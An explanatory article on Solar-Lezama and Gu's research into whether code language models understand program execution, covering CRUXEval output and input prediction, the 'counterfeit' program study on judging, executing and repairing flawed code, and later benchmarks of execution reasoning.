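# Armando Solar-Lezama's research on whether code language models understand program execution

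## Writing code and knowing what it does

Armando Solar-Lezama is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a specification of what they should do. In 2024 he co-wrote two papers about code language models, which are language models trained on program code or used to write and analyse it. He and his co-authors wanted to know whether a model that can write a program can also work out what the program does. This matters in practice because a generated program can look right and be wrong, and some techniques for improving generated code have the model check or fix its own work.

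MIT's *Armando Solar-Lezama* page lists him as Distinguished Professor of Computing and as associate director and chief operating officer of the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), where he also heads the research group on computer-assisted programming. His graduate project at Berkeley was a system named Sketch. In *The Reality & Potential of Program Synthesis with Professor Armando Solar-Lezama*, Woods recounts that Sketch treats synthesis as a search problem. Programmers write the parts they know how to write and leave holes for the rest. The synthesizer proposes code for the holes that works on a few example inputs. A separate checker then looks, within set bounds, for an input on which the completed program violates its specification. If the checker finds one, Sketch adds that input to the examples and searches again. Otherwise, it returns the completed program.

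Sampling a program from a language model involves no such checker. The model generates text that is probable given the request, and nothing in that process compares the finished program with the specification. In his lecture notes, *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, Solar-Lezama (2018) drew a related contrast between synthesis, which traditionally aimed at programs that match the specification precisely, and machine learning, which allows for noisy data. He added that the distinction mattered less by then, since synthesis researchers had also taken up noise and incomplete specifications. Someone with that background would naturally ask what, if anything, replaces the checker when a neural network writes the code. One candidate is the model's own understanding of the program.

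Alex Gu of MIT CSAIL led both papers, and Solar-Lezama contributed to them. Gu did most of his work on the earlier one, *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), during an internship at Meta AI, where four of his five co-authors worked: Baptiste Rozière, Hugh Leather, Gabriel Synnaeve and Sida Wang. Solar-Lezama is fourth of the six authors. The later one, *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024), has seven authors from MIT, Cornell and Berkeley. Solar-Lezama is listed last, a position that in computer science usually goes to a senior researcher.

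### How a model's code gets its score

A language model writes a program one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step the network gives every possible next token i a number z_i, and a formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The program that runs the model then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. T is the temperature. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at T = 1. The more likely token's probability rises to about 0.85 at T = 0.8 and about 0.999 at T = 0.2. The model therefore writes nearly the same program every time at low temperatures and more varied programs at higher ones. Temperature 0 means always taking the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

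Because of this randomness, a model can answer the same request correctly once and incorrectly the next time, and a fair score has to account for that. The standard method comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which presented OpenAI's Codex, a model fine-tuned on public code from GitHub. To grade it, the researchers wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks. Each task gives the model a function's name and arguments and a short description, often with examples. The model writes the function's body, and the graders run it on an average of 7.7 unit tests per task. The researchers wrote the tasks by hand because GitHub, and therefore the training data, already contained solutions to many published problems.

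Running tests was a deliberate choice over comparing a program's text with a reference solution. Programs with almost no text in common can do the same thing, while changing a single symbol can alter what a program does. Chen and colleagues found that the textual similarity scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

The score itself is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. For one task, the graders draw n programs, count the c that pass, and compute

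pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k programs that contain only failures, so subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success. (If fewer than k programs failed, every batch contains a success and pass@k is 1.) With n = 10 samples of which c = 3 are correct, pass@1 = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, which is just the average success rate of a single answer. For k = 5 there are C(7, 5) = 21 batches of failures among C(10, 5) = 252 batches in all, so pass@5 = 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

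Chen and colleagues showed that computing pass@5 from the success rate, as 1 − (1 − 0.30)^5 ≈ 0.83, gives an estimate that is too low on average. They therefore used the counting formula, with 200 samples per task.

Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval tasks with one sample each (pass@1) and 70.2% with a hundred (pass@100). A user benefits from the extra samples only if something picks out a correct program, which the hidden tests do in the benchmark. The best temperature for one of the smaller Codex models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since a large batch gains from the variety that a higher temperature produces. In *CRUXEval*, Gu and colleagues likewise used 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@5.

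### What a passing program leaves open

In their conference slides on CRUXEval, Gu and colleagues show a HumanEval task that asks for a function to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A programmer would write a loop that compares every pair, and a model can write the same loop and pass the tests. But such loops are very common in public code, so passing does not show whether the model could follow the loop step by step or had only learned what code tends to come after such a description.

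A small change to the function would help show whether a model is working from the code or from memory of the task. Suppose someone replaces the "less than" sign with "greater than" and asks what the function returns for the list 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and the threshold 0.5. The intended function returns False, since no two numbers are that close, but the altered one returns True. A model that answers from memory of the task will output False and be wrong.

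There is evidence that models rely on familiar tasks. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, tested Google models on MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python problems for beginners. When they asked for the largest number that could be formed from a list of digits, the model solved a more common problem with similar wording and wrote code that returned the largest digit in the list. But they also found little overlap between the benchmark's solutions and the training data, and programs that passed the tests in the prompt usually passed held-out tests as well, so the models were not simply copying. They had learned something general about which code suits which request, but HumanEval cannot show whether they had also learned what the code does.

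"Understanding" can mean two things here, and arguments about language models often switch between them. In the behavioural sense, a model understands a program to the extent that it can do tasks such as predicting what the program returns, judging whether it meets its specification, and repairing it when it doesn't. Both of the 2024 papers test this. In the internal sense, a model understands a program to the extent that its activations, the numbers it computes to produce its next token, represent the states the program passes through as it runs. A model could in principle have such a representation and fail to use it, or answer many questions correctly without one.

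### Earlier attempts to have models execute code

Researchers had tried behavioural tests before 2024. Austin and colleagues gave their largest model, with 137 billion parameters, the correct programs from MBPP and asked what each would return on a given input. With only the code in the prompt, the model was right 16.4% of the time. With two input-output examples instead of the code, it was right 27.2% of the time. With both, it was right 28.8% of the time, the best result of any prompt they tried.

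It is odd that the two examples helped far more than the code, since only the code fully determines the answer. Adding the code to the examples gained less than two points. The authors concluded that models are "in some sense not really 'reading' the source code". Training the model further on execution problems brought the code-only figure to just 20.8%.

The model wrote a passing program for about 60% of the problems, but comparing that figure with its accuracy at predicting outputs overstates the gap between the two abilities. A problem counted as solved if any of 80 samples passed, while each output prediction was a single greedy answer. Comparing the prompts with and without the code is more informative.

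The models may have struggled partly because they had to answer immediately. Such a network does a fixed amount of computation per token, no matter how many times the program's loop runs. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) therefore trained models to write their intermediate steps in a "scratchpad". For a Python program, the scratchpad held a trace, which listed each line in the order it was executed, followed by the values of the local variables after that line. On small synthetic programs, a fine-tuned model that answered directly was right 20% of the time, and one that wrote traces was right 41.5%.

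Human-written programs were harder. Nye and colleagues used 212 MBPP tasks whose traces were short enough to fit the model's output limit, and counted a task as solved only if the model predicted the right output for all three of its inputs. After training on 374 tasks, the model scored 5.1% with the scratchpad and 10.3% when it answered directly. They then had the model write thousands of programs, ran these in a Python interpreter and trained on the recorded traces. Even programs that failed their original task could be used, because the interpreter still recorded their true traces. The scratchpad score rose to 17.3%, and to 26.6% with further traces and single-line examples from other collections. The model got every step of all three traces right for 24.6% of the tasks, so most of its successes were not lucky guesses. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) returned to training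 models on execution traces and used CRUXEval as one of the tests.

Scratchpads also helped without any extra training. When Nye and colleagues put three example traces in the prompt, their model got 26.5% of the synthetic programs right, against 11% for direct answers, though they scored the traces a little more leniently. Fine-tuning gave higher scores. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used prompting alone on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. They showed a model a few solved problems with the reasoning written out in ordinary language, and the model then wrote its own reasoning before answering. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought. With eight worked examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, set a record on a benchmark of school mathematics problems. In that study, the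 gains appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the extra text helped only by giving the model more time to compute. When the model printed a row of dots instead of reasoning, or gave its reasoning after the answer, it was about as accurate as it had been without reasoning.

How to interpret a test of execution depends on whether the model must give a program's output immediately or may write out each step first. The two tasks differ much as mental arithmetic differs from arithmetic on paper. Gu and his co-authors ran both kinds of test, and their results differ accordingly.

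### Looking inside the network

The relevant study of understanding in the internal sense is *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* by Jin and Rinard (2023), two other CSAIL researchers, who thanked Solar-Lezama for comments on an earlier version. They trained a model from scratch on Karel, a teaching language in which five commands move a robot around a grid and have it pick up or put down markers. Each of the 500,000 training texts contained five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after, followed by a program that turned each "before" into its "after". The texts never showed the grids in between. By the end of training, the model could write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grid pairs.

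Jin and Rinard then looked for the missing grids in the model's activations. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to extract three facts from the activations partway through a program: where the robot was relative to its start, which way it faced, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. A probe with one hidden layer scored 79.1% on a combined measure of the three. During the second half of training, probe accuracy and the model's ability to write correct programs rose closely together.

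Jin and Rinard tested whether the activations held only a list of the commands so far, which the probe itself had learned to execute. They changed what the commands meant while keeping the activations the same. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings; in another, all five commands got new meanings. They then trained new probes to recover the robot's situation under the altered rules. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new rules should have been about as easy to learn as the old ones. Instead, accuracy fell to 76.7% for the swap and 66.7% when all five meanings changed.

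The drop for the swap is small, as expected, since a probe can do most of the task by mirroring the robot's true path. The harsher version is better evidence, and it suggests that the network had learned to represent some of what the commands do, although it was trained only to predict the next token. This counts against the claim that such training can never yield more than surface patterns. It is much weaker evidence about commercial models, because the Karel programs were at most ten commands long in training and had no loops or branches, and because a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it when writing code.

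A programmer also couldn't use a good probe result to decide whether to believe a model's claim that a particular Python function is correct. That requires asking the model about programs and checking its answers, which also works for models such as GPT-4, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect. Gu and colleagues knew of no public benchmark before CRUXEval that tested the execution ability of code language models.

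## CRUXEval: predicting what short programs do

CRUXEval is a set of 800 short Python functions, each with an input and the corresponding output. The benchmark has two tasks, which the model must do without running the code. In output prediction, the model gets the function and the input and must predict the output. In input prediction, it gets the function and the output and must find an input that produces that output.

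### Building the benchmark

Gu and colleagues had Code Llama, an openly available 34-billion-parameter model from Meta, write the functions. Each prompt named one of 69 built-in Python methods for handling strings, lists and dictionaries, such as the one that pads a number with leading zeros. Code Llama then wrote a function that used the method, along with five inputs to try it on. Each prompt also contained two worked examples. The researchers rotated these because when the pair stayed the same, about 60,000 attempts yielded only about 5,000 different functions. They also found that random-looking strings in the examples, such as "bnasadl", led to much harder problems than common words did, presumably because a model can't guess what happens to such strings.

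Code Llama wrote 102,000 functions, and the researchers ran them to get the correct outputs. They then filtered the results to get problems that a good programmer could solve in about a minute without taking notes. They kept functions of 75 to 300 characters that finished within two seconds and didn't crash. They rejected randomness and anything else that could make the output vary from run to run. They also rejected decimal numbers and division, and allowed other whole-number operations only if one of the numbers was 3 or less, so wrong answers on CRUXEval are rarely due to hard arithmetic.

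A smaller benchmark takes less compute to run but gives noisier scores. To choose a size, the researchers drew random sets of problems from a pool of about 1,700 and checked how often Code Llama 13B beat the larger Code Llama 34B by chance. With 800 problems, this hardly ever happened. Even then, the choice of problems shifts a model's score by about 1.5 percentage points, so a gap of one or two points between two models means little.

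Code Llama might also have had an advantage on problems it wrote itself. Gu and colleagues checked this by building trial versions of the benchmark with functions from other models. The models they tested ranked in the same order whichever model wrote the problems.

### One function, two questions

The grader scores answers with assertions, which are lines of Python that stop the program with an error if a condition is false. For output prediction, it runs "assert f(input) == answer" with the model's answer filled in. For input prediction, it runs "assert f(answer) == output", so it accepts any input that produces the given output, even an unanticipated one.

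One of the paper's sample functions uses Python's rstrip method, which removes every copy of a given character from the end of a string. The function strips any a's from the end of its input, then strips any e's from the end of the result, and returns what is left.

Suppose the input is "xxxxaaee". The first step looks for the letter a at the end of the string. The string ends in e, so nothing changes. The second step removes the two e's, and the function returns "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", which would be correct if the two steps were in the opposite order.

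GPT-4 did better when it had to predict an input for the same function from its output. Asked for an input that would make the function return "xxxxaa", it proposed "xxxxaae", which is correct because the final e prevents the first step from changing the a's. Such differences between the two tasks seem to be common. Functions that were hard for models in one task were not especially likely to be hard in the other, although models that did well on one task overall also did well on the other.

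### Results in 2024

Gu and colleagues tested about twenty models, including the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI offered in October 2023. For some of them they also tried a chain of thought. These are the pass@1 scores, the average success rates of a single answer:

| Model | Input, direct | Output, direct | Input, chain of thought | Output, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 39.0% | 38.4% | 39.1% | 39.3% |
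| Code Llama 34B | 46.5% | 41.1% | 50.4% | 46.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.2% | 50.0% | 49.1% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4 | 67.1% | 63.4% | 74.8% | 81.9% |

Writing out the steps in a chain of thought helped models predict outputs more than it helped them find inputs. This makes sense, since predicting an output only requires following the program forwards, while finding an input requires working backwards from the result. The reasoning also led weaker models to make new mistakes. With a chain of thought, Code Llama 34B went from mostly wrong to mostly right on 77 output problems, but from mostly right to mostly wrong on 59 others.

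The comparison with HumanEval, the benchmark of writing functions from descriptions, is probably the paper's most useful result. Several groups had fine-tuned open models on data generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two of the resulting models, WizardCoder 34B and Phind 34B, scored over 20 points higher than Code Llama 34B on HumanEval. On CRUXEval they showed no comparable gain. WizardCoder got 42.8% on inputs and 41.2% on outputs, and Phind got 47.9% and 38.3%. Phi-1, a small model trained on similar data, beat most of the larger models on HumanEval and came near the bottom on CRUXEval. Among base models, which hadn't had this extra training, higher scores on one benchmark did go with higher scores on the other. So the two abilities can grow together, but training aimed at writing short functions can raise the HumanEval score without improving a model's grasp of what code does. (The HumanEval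 scores came from other groups' reports, and Gu and colleagues did not rerun them.)

They also trained Code Llama 34B on the prediction tasks, using about 140,000 functions generated in the same way. Its accuracy on new problems rose and then levelled off, while its accuracy on the training problems kept rising. In one run they trained it on the benchmark's own functions with different inputs, and its accuracy still stayed below 70%. According to the CRUXEval project page, this was enough to match GPT-4's direct answers. Accuracy on input prediction was almost 10 points lower when the training examples had the form "f(input) == output" and the test had the form "output == f(input)" than when the formats matched. The two forms mean the same thing in Python, so the model had learned something narrower than how to execute a function.

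### Where GPT-4 failed

GPT-4 with a chain of thought failed all ten attempts on 54 output problems and 65 input problems. Random slips wouldn't produce such consistent failures. For 22 functions, the model failed both the output and the input problem. Gu and colleagues read these functions and found that most were simple.

In one of the output problems GPT-4 failed, the function returns "Half Life" if a number lies between 0 and 1000 and isn't 6174, and "Not found" otherwise. For 6173, GPT-4 answered "Half Life" every time, when the correct answer is "Not found". Splitting the condition into two separate comparisons made no difference. Another problem depends on whether the string "uMeGndkGh" ends in "kG", and GPT-4 wrongly answered that it does. Each of these problems has only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time.

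Models may fail on some string problems because a token often spans several characters, which makes it harder to count or compare single letters. Familiarity also seems to matter. When GPT-4 answered directly, it scored zero on the eight output problems that used Python's center method, which pads a string on both sides. The researchers suspected that models did badly on such methods because the methods are rare in the training data.

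The models may have been recalling familiar code instead of following it. Gu and colleagues ran a simple test of this by replacing the variable names with x0, x1 and so on. The Code Llama models' pass@1 scores changed by less than 3 points, so they weren't relying much on meaningful names. The functions were also new in 2024, so models couldn't have seen the problems before, but that can no longer be assumed.

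### Changing the inputs

By late 2025 the best models had nearly perfect scores on output prediction. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, asked how far such scores can be trusted. They took 684 of the CRUXEval functions and altered the original input of each to make ten new ones, setting aside inputs that crashed the program for a separate test. They then asked GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3 Pro and 11 open models with at most 14 billion parameters to predict the outputs. The open models scored between 12% and 67% on the original inputs, and most of their scores changed little on the altered ones.

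| Model | Original input | Altered inputs | Programs with all ten altered inputs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |

GPT-5.2 got all ten inputs right for 56% of the programs, compared with its 99% on the original inputs. If its errors had been spread evenly and independently, the 56% would have been only 0.796^10, or about 10%, so the errors were concentrated in certain programs. In the programs where it made errors, it got nearly half of the altered inputs wrong, yet it had predicted the original output correctly for almost all of these programs too. One correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow a program, and ten correct predictions are much stronger evidence.

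Differences in how much each model reasoned before answering probably explain part of this result. Spiess and colleagues used the default settings, as many developers do. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2's default reasoning effort is "none". Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists "high" as the default for Gemini 3, and Replicate's *gpt-5-nano* lists "medium" for GPT-5 Nano. The prompt also told the models to output only the answer. So GPT-5.2 probably answered immediately while the other two worked through the steps first, which would explain how a small, cheap model beat a flagship. Spiess and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-5 Nano is a compressed model and that compression made it less prone to overfitting. The difference in settings is a simpler explanation, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 did so well on the original inputs under the same settings.

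Memorised answers might explain GPT-5.2's advantage on the original inputs. CRUXEval has been public since January 2024, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page lists the model's knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025. Other results from Spiess and colleagues also suggest memorisation. GPT-5.2's score on the original inputs fell from 99% to about 76% when they renamed the variables or rewrote the code without changing what it does. It also fell to 76% when they reworded the prompt, and with that prompt the model scored 76% on the altered inputs too. The original inputs were therefore no easier in themselves. GPT-5.2 did better on them only when the function, the input and the prompt were all in their usual form.

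This is suggestive, but a model that had memorised the answers should arguably still recall many of them when the instructions change. An unnoticed difference between the first run and the later ones could also produce this pattern. Running GPT-5.2 again at several reasoning levels, with both prompts, would help determine the cause.

The prompt certainly lowered scores on inputs that crash a program, because it required a literal value and didn't mention errors. GPT-5.2 correctly predicted the error 15% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 49% and GPT-5 Nano 72%. When Spiess and colleagues added an instruction to report any error, with one example, the scores rose to 81%, 98% and 88%. Most of GPT-5.2's failures here came from following the prompt too literally, not from an inability to predict the crash. This can't explain the fall from 99% to 80%, because that comparison excluded the crashing inputs.

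Recall of published answers can't explain Gemini 3 Pro's result. The model predicted outputs for thousands of new inputs almost without error, and it still got 96% when the researchers rewrote the code and 98% when they renamed the variables. So at least one model from 2025 understood short functions in the behavioural sense, as far as predicting outputs goes.

It is debatable how much understanding this shows. Output prediction tests whether a model can apply the rules of the language to one input at a time. A Python interpreter gets every output right, but nobody would say it knows what a program is for or whether the program does what its author wanted. Input prediction requires somewhat more, since the model has to work out which inputs lead to a given result, but Spiess and colleagues didn't test it.

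### Longer programs and longer runs

CRUXEval is also limited by the size of its functions, which are 3 to 13 lines long. *Evaluating LLMs Code Reasoning Under Real-World Context* (2026) criticises such benchmarks for using code "far from real-world complexity". Spiess and colleagues found that even within CRUXEval, average accuracy across their models fell from 59% on runs with at most one decision, such as an if-test or a pass through a loop, to 34% on runs with more than 27 decisions. Only Gemini 3 Pro showed no such decline.

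Chen, Bucur and colleagues tested models on larger programs in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026). They built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming contests. For each case, models had to predict the program's final output for two inputs, one that leads to a short run and one that leads to a long run. They also had to predict the values of several variables at two points in the long run, partway through a loop and just after it. The models could not use tools or execute code. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers tested each model with reasoning set to high and with reasoning off, or at its minimum for GPT-5.6 Sol.

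| Model and reasoning | Short run | Long run | Inside loop | After loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
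| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Across all four tasks, reasoning added 33 to 55 points. This is a much larger effect than chain of thought had on GPT-4, and it supports the suspicion that GPT-5.2's default setting lowered its score in the test with altered inputs. A prediction score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reasoning setting.

When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the model and the type of question, neither the length of the run nor the amount of data in memory clearly predicted errors, so the data don't quite show that models lose track of the variables as a run gets longer. A different input changes the numbers and the path through the program as well as the length of the run, and the questions about variables require several correct values instead of one output.

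Models may also predict the output without simulating the run. One of the contest programs reads a string of zeros and ones and updates a few counters at each digit. For the short input, 00110, five updates give the answer 9. The long input repeats "01" 501 times, so a full simulation takes 1,002 updates. But the totals after the first three repetitions are 2, 6 and 12, which fit the formula n × (n + 1), where n is the number of repetitions. For n = 501, the formula gives 251,502, the correct output. A model that finds this pattern arguably understands the program better than one that simulates every step, but the score doesn't distinguish between them. Such shortcuts might be one reason GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted the final output of long runs more often than the variables after the loop.

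Every model failed almost all the questions in one part of the test, which used a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, with 30 different inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions correctly, and no other setting got any right. A single routine can't represent library code in general, but this one is closer to what professional programmers work with than a 13-line function is.

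Tests that require every step are harder still. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) introduced TraceEval, in which a model must predict everything a program prints as it records its own steps, up to 300 lines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 5.6% of the traces exactly right. The score is low partly because the researchers kept only the 75 hardest programs in each of 14 languages, after dropping those on which all three of their trial models had failed almost completely. All-or-nothing scoring also lowers it, since a model with a 99% chance of getting each line right would reproduce a 300-line trace only about 5% of the time.

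A similar decline appears in Prolog, where a program is a set of facts and rules, and running it means searching for a proof. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested whether eight frontier models could judge if statements followed from such programs. When proofs were more than ten steps deep, accuracy fell towards chance, and the models increasingly answered that no proof existed. The programs had no recursion or loops. Most of the models could write at most 64,000 tokens per answer, and the researchers acknowledge that a higher limit might have raised scores on the deepest proofs.

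## Counterfeit programs: judging, executing and repairing plausible mistakes

CRUXEval's functions have no real purpose, so a model that predicts their outputs has little to go on except the code. The programs that people ask models to write do have a purpose, and an incorrect program often looks much like a correct one. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu and colleagues tested whether models understand such incorrect programs, which they called counterfeits. A counterfeit is an incorrect program that a model generated at a moderate temperature and that passes some weak check of correctness.

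One of their examples is a function named same_length, which should report whether any two strings in a list of distinct strings have the same length. A correct version collects the lengths, drops the duplicates and checks whether fewer lengths remain than strings. The counterfeit compares the lengths of paired strings, but it pairs each string with itself. It therefore returns True for every non-empty list, including "a", "bb", "ccc", for which the specification gives the answer False.

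This mistake isn't hard to see, and Gu and colleagues say a person could easily spot many of the counterfeits. The weak check excludes only hopeless programs, such as a version of same_length that usually returns the list joined to a copy of itself.

### Collecting the programs

The researchers sampled programs at a temperature of 0.6 from several sizes of Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder and from StarCoder, all openly available models. The tasks came from three collections, and each had its own weak check:

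| Collection | Tasks | What a wrong program had to do to count |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 short functions | Pass at least 10% of the tests in EvalPlus, a larger set of tests for the same tasks |
| LeetCode | 130 job-interview problems | Run to the end in time without crashing |
| ODEX | 479 tasks using many Python libraries | Be grammatical Python of under 500 characters |

The researchers then built 12 test sets, each with one model's programs for one collection of problems. Each set contained five correct programs and five counterfeits per problem, and they dropped problems with too few of either. The sets ranged from 360 to 1,190 programs. A judge that guessed at random would be right 50% of the time.

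### Judging

In the correctness-checking test, a model was given the specification and a program, wrote out its reasoning, and then judged whether the program was correct for all inputs. For the open models, the researchers took the majority verdict of ten attempts. The HumanEval prompt included a worked example that explained a typical bug, nearly the same as the one in same_length.

The figures below are the percentage of programs each model judged to be correct, based on counts that Gu and colleagues published for three of the sets. A perfect judge would score 0% on the counterfeits and 100% on the correct programs.

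| Judge | HumanEval: counterfeit | HumanEval: correct | LeetCode: counterfeit | LeetCode: correct | ODEX: counterfeit | ODEX: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 34B | 54% | 68% | 98% | 99% | 68% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 70% | 94% | 77% | 87% | 64% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 90% | 92% | 96% | 57% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 19% | 87% | 16% | 66% | 12% | 70% |

Overall, the first three judges were right about 60% of the time on HumanEval and ODEX, and barely beat guessing on LeetCode. They accepted most of the counterfeits. The smaller DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B approved 324 of the 345 HumanEval counterfeits, so its approval was almost no evidence that a program was correct.

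GPT-4 did much better, scoring 84% on HumanEval, 75% on LeetCode and 79% on ODEX. It didn't share the tendency to judge programs correct, and on LeetCode and ODEX it tended to do the opposite, rejecting about a third of the correct programs. On HumanEval, GPT-4 was also more likely to accept a counterfeit that passed more of the tests, whereas most models' verdicts had little to do with how close a program was to correct.

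Some of GPT-4's apparent errors may come from the labels. Gu and colleagues found that HumanEval's specifications are often vague and that some EvalPlus tests are too strict, so they counted a program as correct if it passed all the original tests and at least 95% of the EvalPlus ones. GPT-4 could therefore be marked wrong for rejecting a program that has a real fault. But this is unlikely to explain the LeetCode result, because the correct programs there had passed LeetCode's own grading.

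### How the judges missed mistakes

The researchers read verdicts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found three common ways the models missed mistakes. Sometimes the model overlooked the same detail of the specification that the program got wrong. One task is to check whether every opening bracket in a string has a matching closing bracket. The counterfeit only compares the number of each, so it accepts "><<>", which the specification lists as a case for False. GPT-3.5 approved the program, yet when the researchers asked it to write the function itself, it took into account that a closing bracket has to come after its opening bracket.

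In other cases, the program's general method was right and the judge missed a small mistake in the code. GPT-4 judged one such program correct on a LeetCode problem about whole numbers whose square has digits that can be split into pieces that add up to the original number. For example, 36 qualifies because its square is 1296 and 1 + 29 + 6 = 36. The counterfeit tries different splits but stops as soon as the running total reaches the original number, even if digits remain. It therefore wrongly accepts 37, whose square is 1369, because it stops at 1 + 36 and ignores the 9.

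In the oddest errors, the judge found the mistake but still called the program correct. One function was supposed to pick out the words in a sentence with a given number of consonants, but it only recognised lowercase ones. GPT-4 pointed this out, then concluded that the program was correct if the input was all lowercase or capitals didn't matter. But an example in the specification gives "Mary" as a word with three consonants, and the program counts only two. GPT-4 had correctly identified what the code did, so a wrong verdict doesn't always show a failure to follow the program.

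### Executing

For the execution test, the researchers removed the specification and asked the models what a program returns on a given input. They left out ODEX, where many programs modify files, and dropped long runs and difficult arithmetic, as they had for CRUXEval. They told the models to follow the code even if it was wrong. The prompt for the open models included an example of this, a function named add_one that adds 2.

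A counterfeit returns the right answer on some inputs and a wrong one on others. Models predicted its output much better on the inputs where it happened to be right. On the other inputs, they often gave the output that a correct program would have returned, and some models gave that output more often than the true one. GPT-4 made this error less often, though it too was clearly worse on the inputs where the counterfeits went wrong. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote out their reasoning in this test, while the open models answered directly because reasoning hadn't helped them.)

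One of GPT-4's errors involved another bracket-matching function, correct_bracketing. Its first lines mistakenly return False if the string contains a closing bracket anywhere, so it rejects every properly matched string except the empty one. On the input "()", the function returns False at once. GPT-4 noted that the string did contain a closing bracket, "but only after" the opening one, and concluded that the function would continue. The code doesn't test which bracket comes first. A sensible bracket checker would, and GPT-4 seems to have assumed that this one did.

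In another example, the same thing happens at the last step. The function `sort_even` should sort the values at every second position of a list, starting with the first, and leave the rest where they are. The counterfeit splits the list in two and recombines the halves with Python's `zip` function, which stops when the shorter half runs out, so for `[1, 2, 3]` it returns `[1, 2]`. GPT-4 traced the program correctly and wrote that `zip` would stop early, but then answered `[1, 2, 3]`.

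Gu and colleagues suggest that the models may be "hallucinating the semantics" of wrong programs, since they never saw the specification. But the models saw the functions' names and any comments in the code, which often reveal what a program is for. In one case GPT-4 appears to have followed a comment instead of the line below it. HumanEval had also been public since 2021, so the models may have recognised some of the tasks. Whichever of these clues they used, the models based their answers partly on what the program was meant to do. The altered HumanEval function discussed earlier illustrated the same risk with familiar tasks.

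The measure of confusion is less reliable, though, for functions that can only return True or False. When a counterfeit of such a function returns the wrong value, any wrong prediction of that value will match the correct program's output, whether the model mistook the counterfeit for the correct program or made an unrelated error. The correct_bracketing case would count as confusion either way, and only GPT-4's written reasoning shows what happened. Cases like sort_even are stronger evidence of confusion, because a random error would rarely produce exactly the list the correct program returns.

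The best models of 2025 would probably do far better on this test, since Gemini 3 Pro predicted the outputs of CRUXEval functions almost perfectly. That result isn't conclusive, however, because CRUXEval's functions have no recognisable purpose that could mislead a model about their output.

### Repairing

In the repair test, a model received a counterfeit and its specification and was told that the program had failed some hidden tests, but not which ones. It couldn't run anything. It had to explain the problem and then write a corrected program.

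Instead of repairing a wrong program, a model can resample, starting again from the specification, so repair is only worth doing if it succeeds more often than resampling. For each problem, the researchers sampled 50 repairs of each of the five counterfeits and compared the average success rate with the model's ordinary pass@1.

Repair usually did worse than resampling. It did best with DeepSeek-Coder 33B on HumanEval, where it beat resampling on 35 of 81 problems. In the other five combinations of model and collection, it did better on 11% to 23% of the problems. With Code Llama 34B on HumanEval, for example, it did better on 14 of 82.

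Gu and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't understand why the programs were wrong. This is plausible, but the repairs may instead have failed because the prompt includes the wrong program, and language models tend to stay close to text in their prompt. A model might therefore reproduce much of the old program even if its explanation of the bug was right. The paper doesn't report how often a correct explanation was followed by a failed repair, which would help separate the two possibilities.

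### Which counterfeits were hard

Gu and colleagues found that models were about as bad at telling correct programs from incorrect ones on problems they usually solved as on problems they usually failed. However, how often a model solved a problem correlated modestly with how well it executed and repaired programs for that problem.

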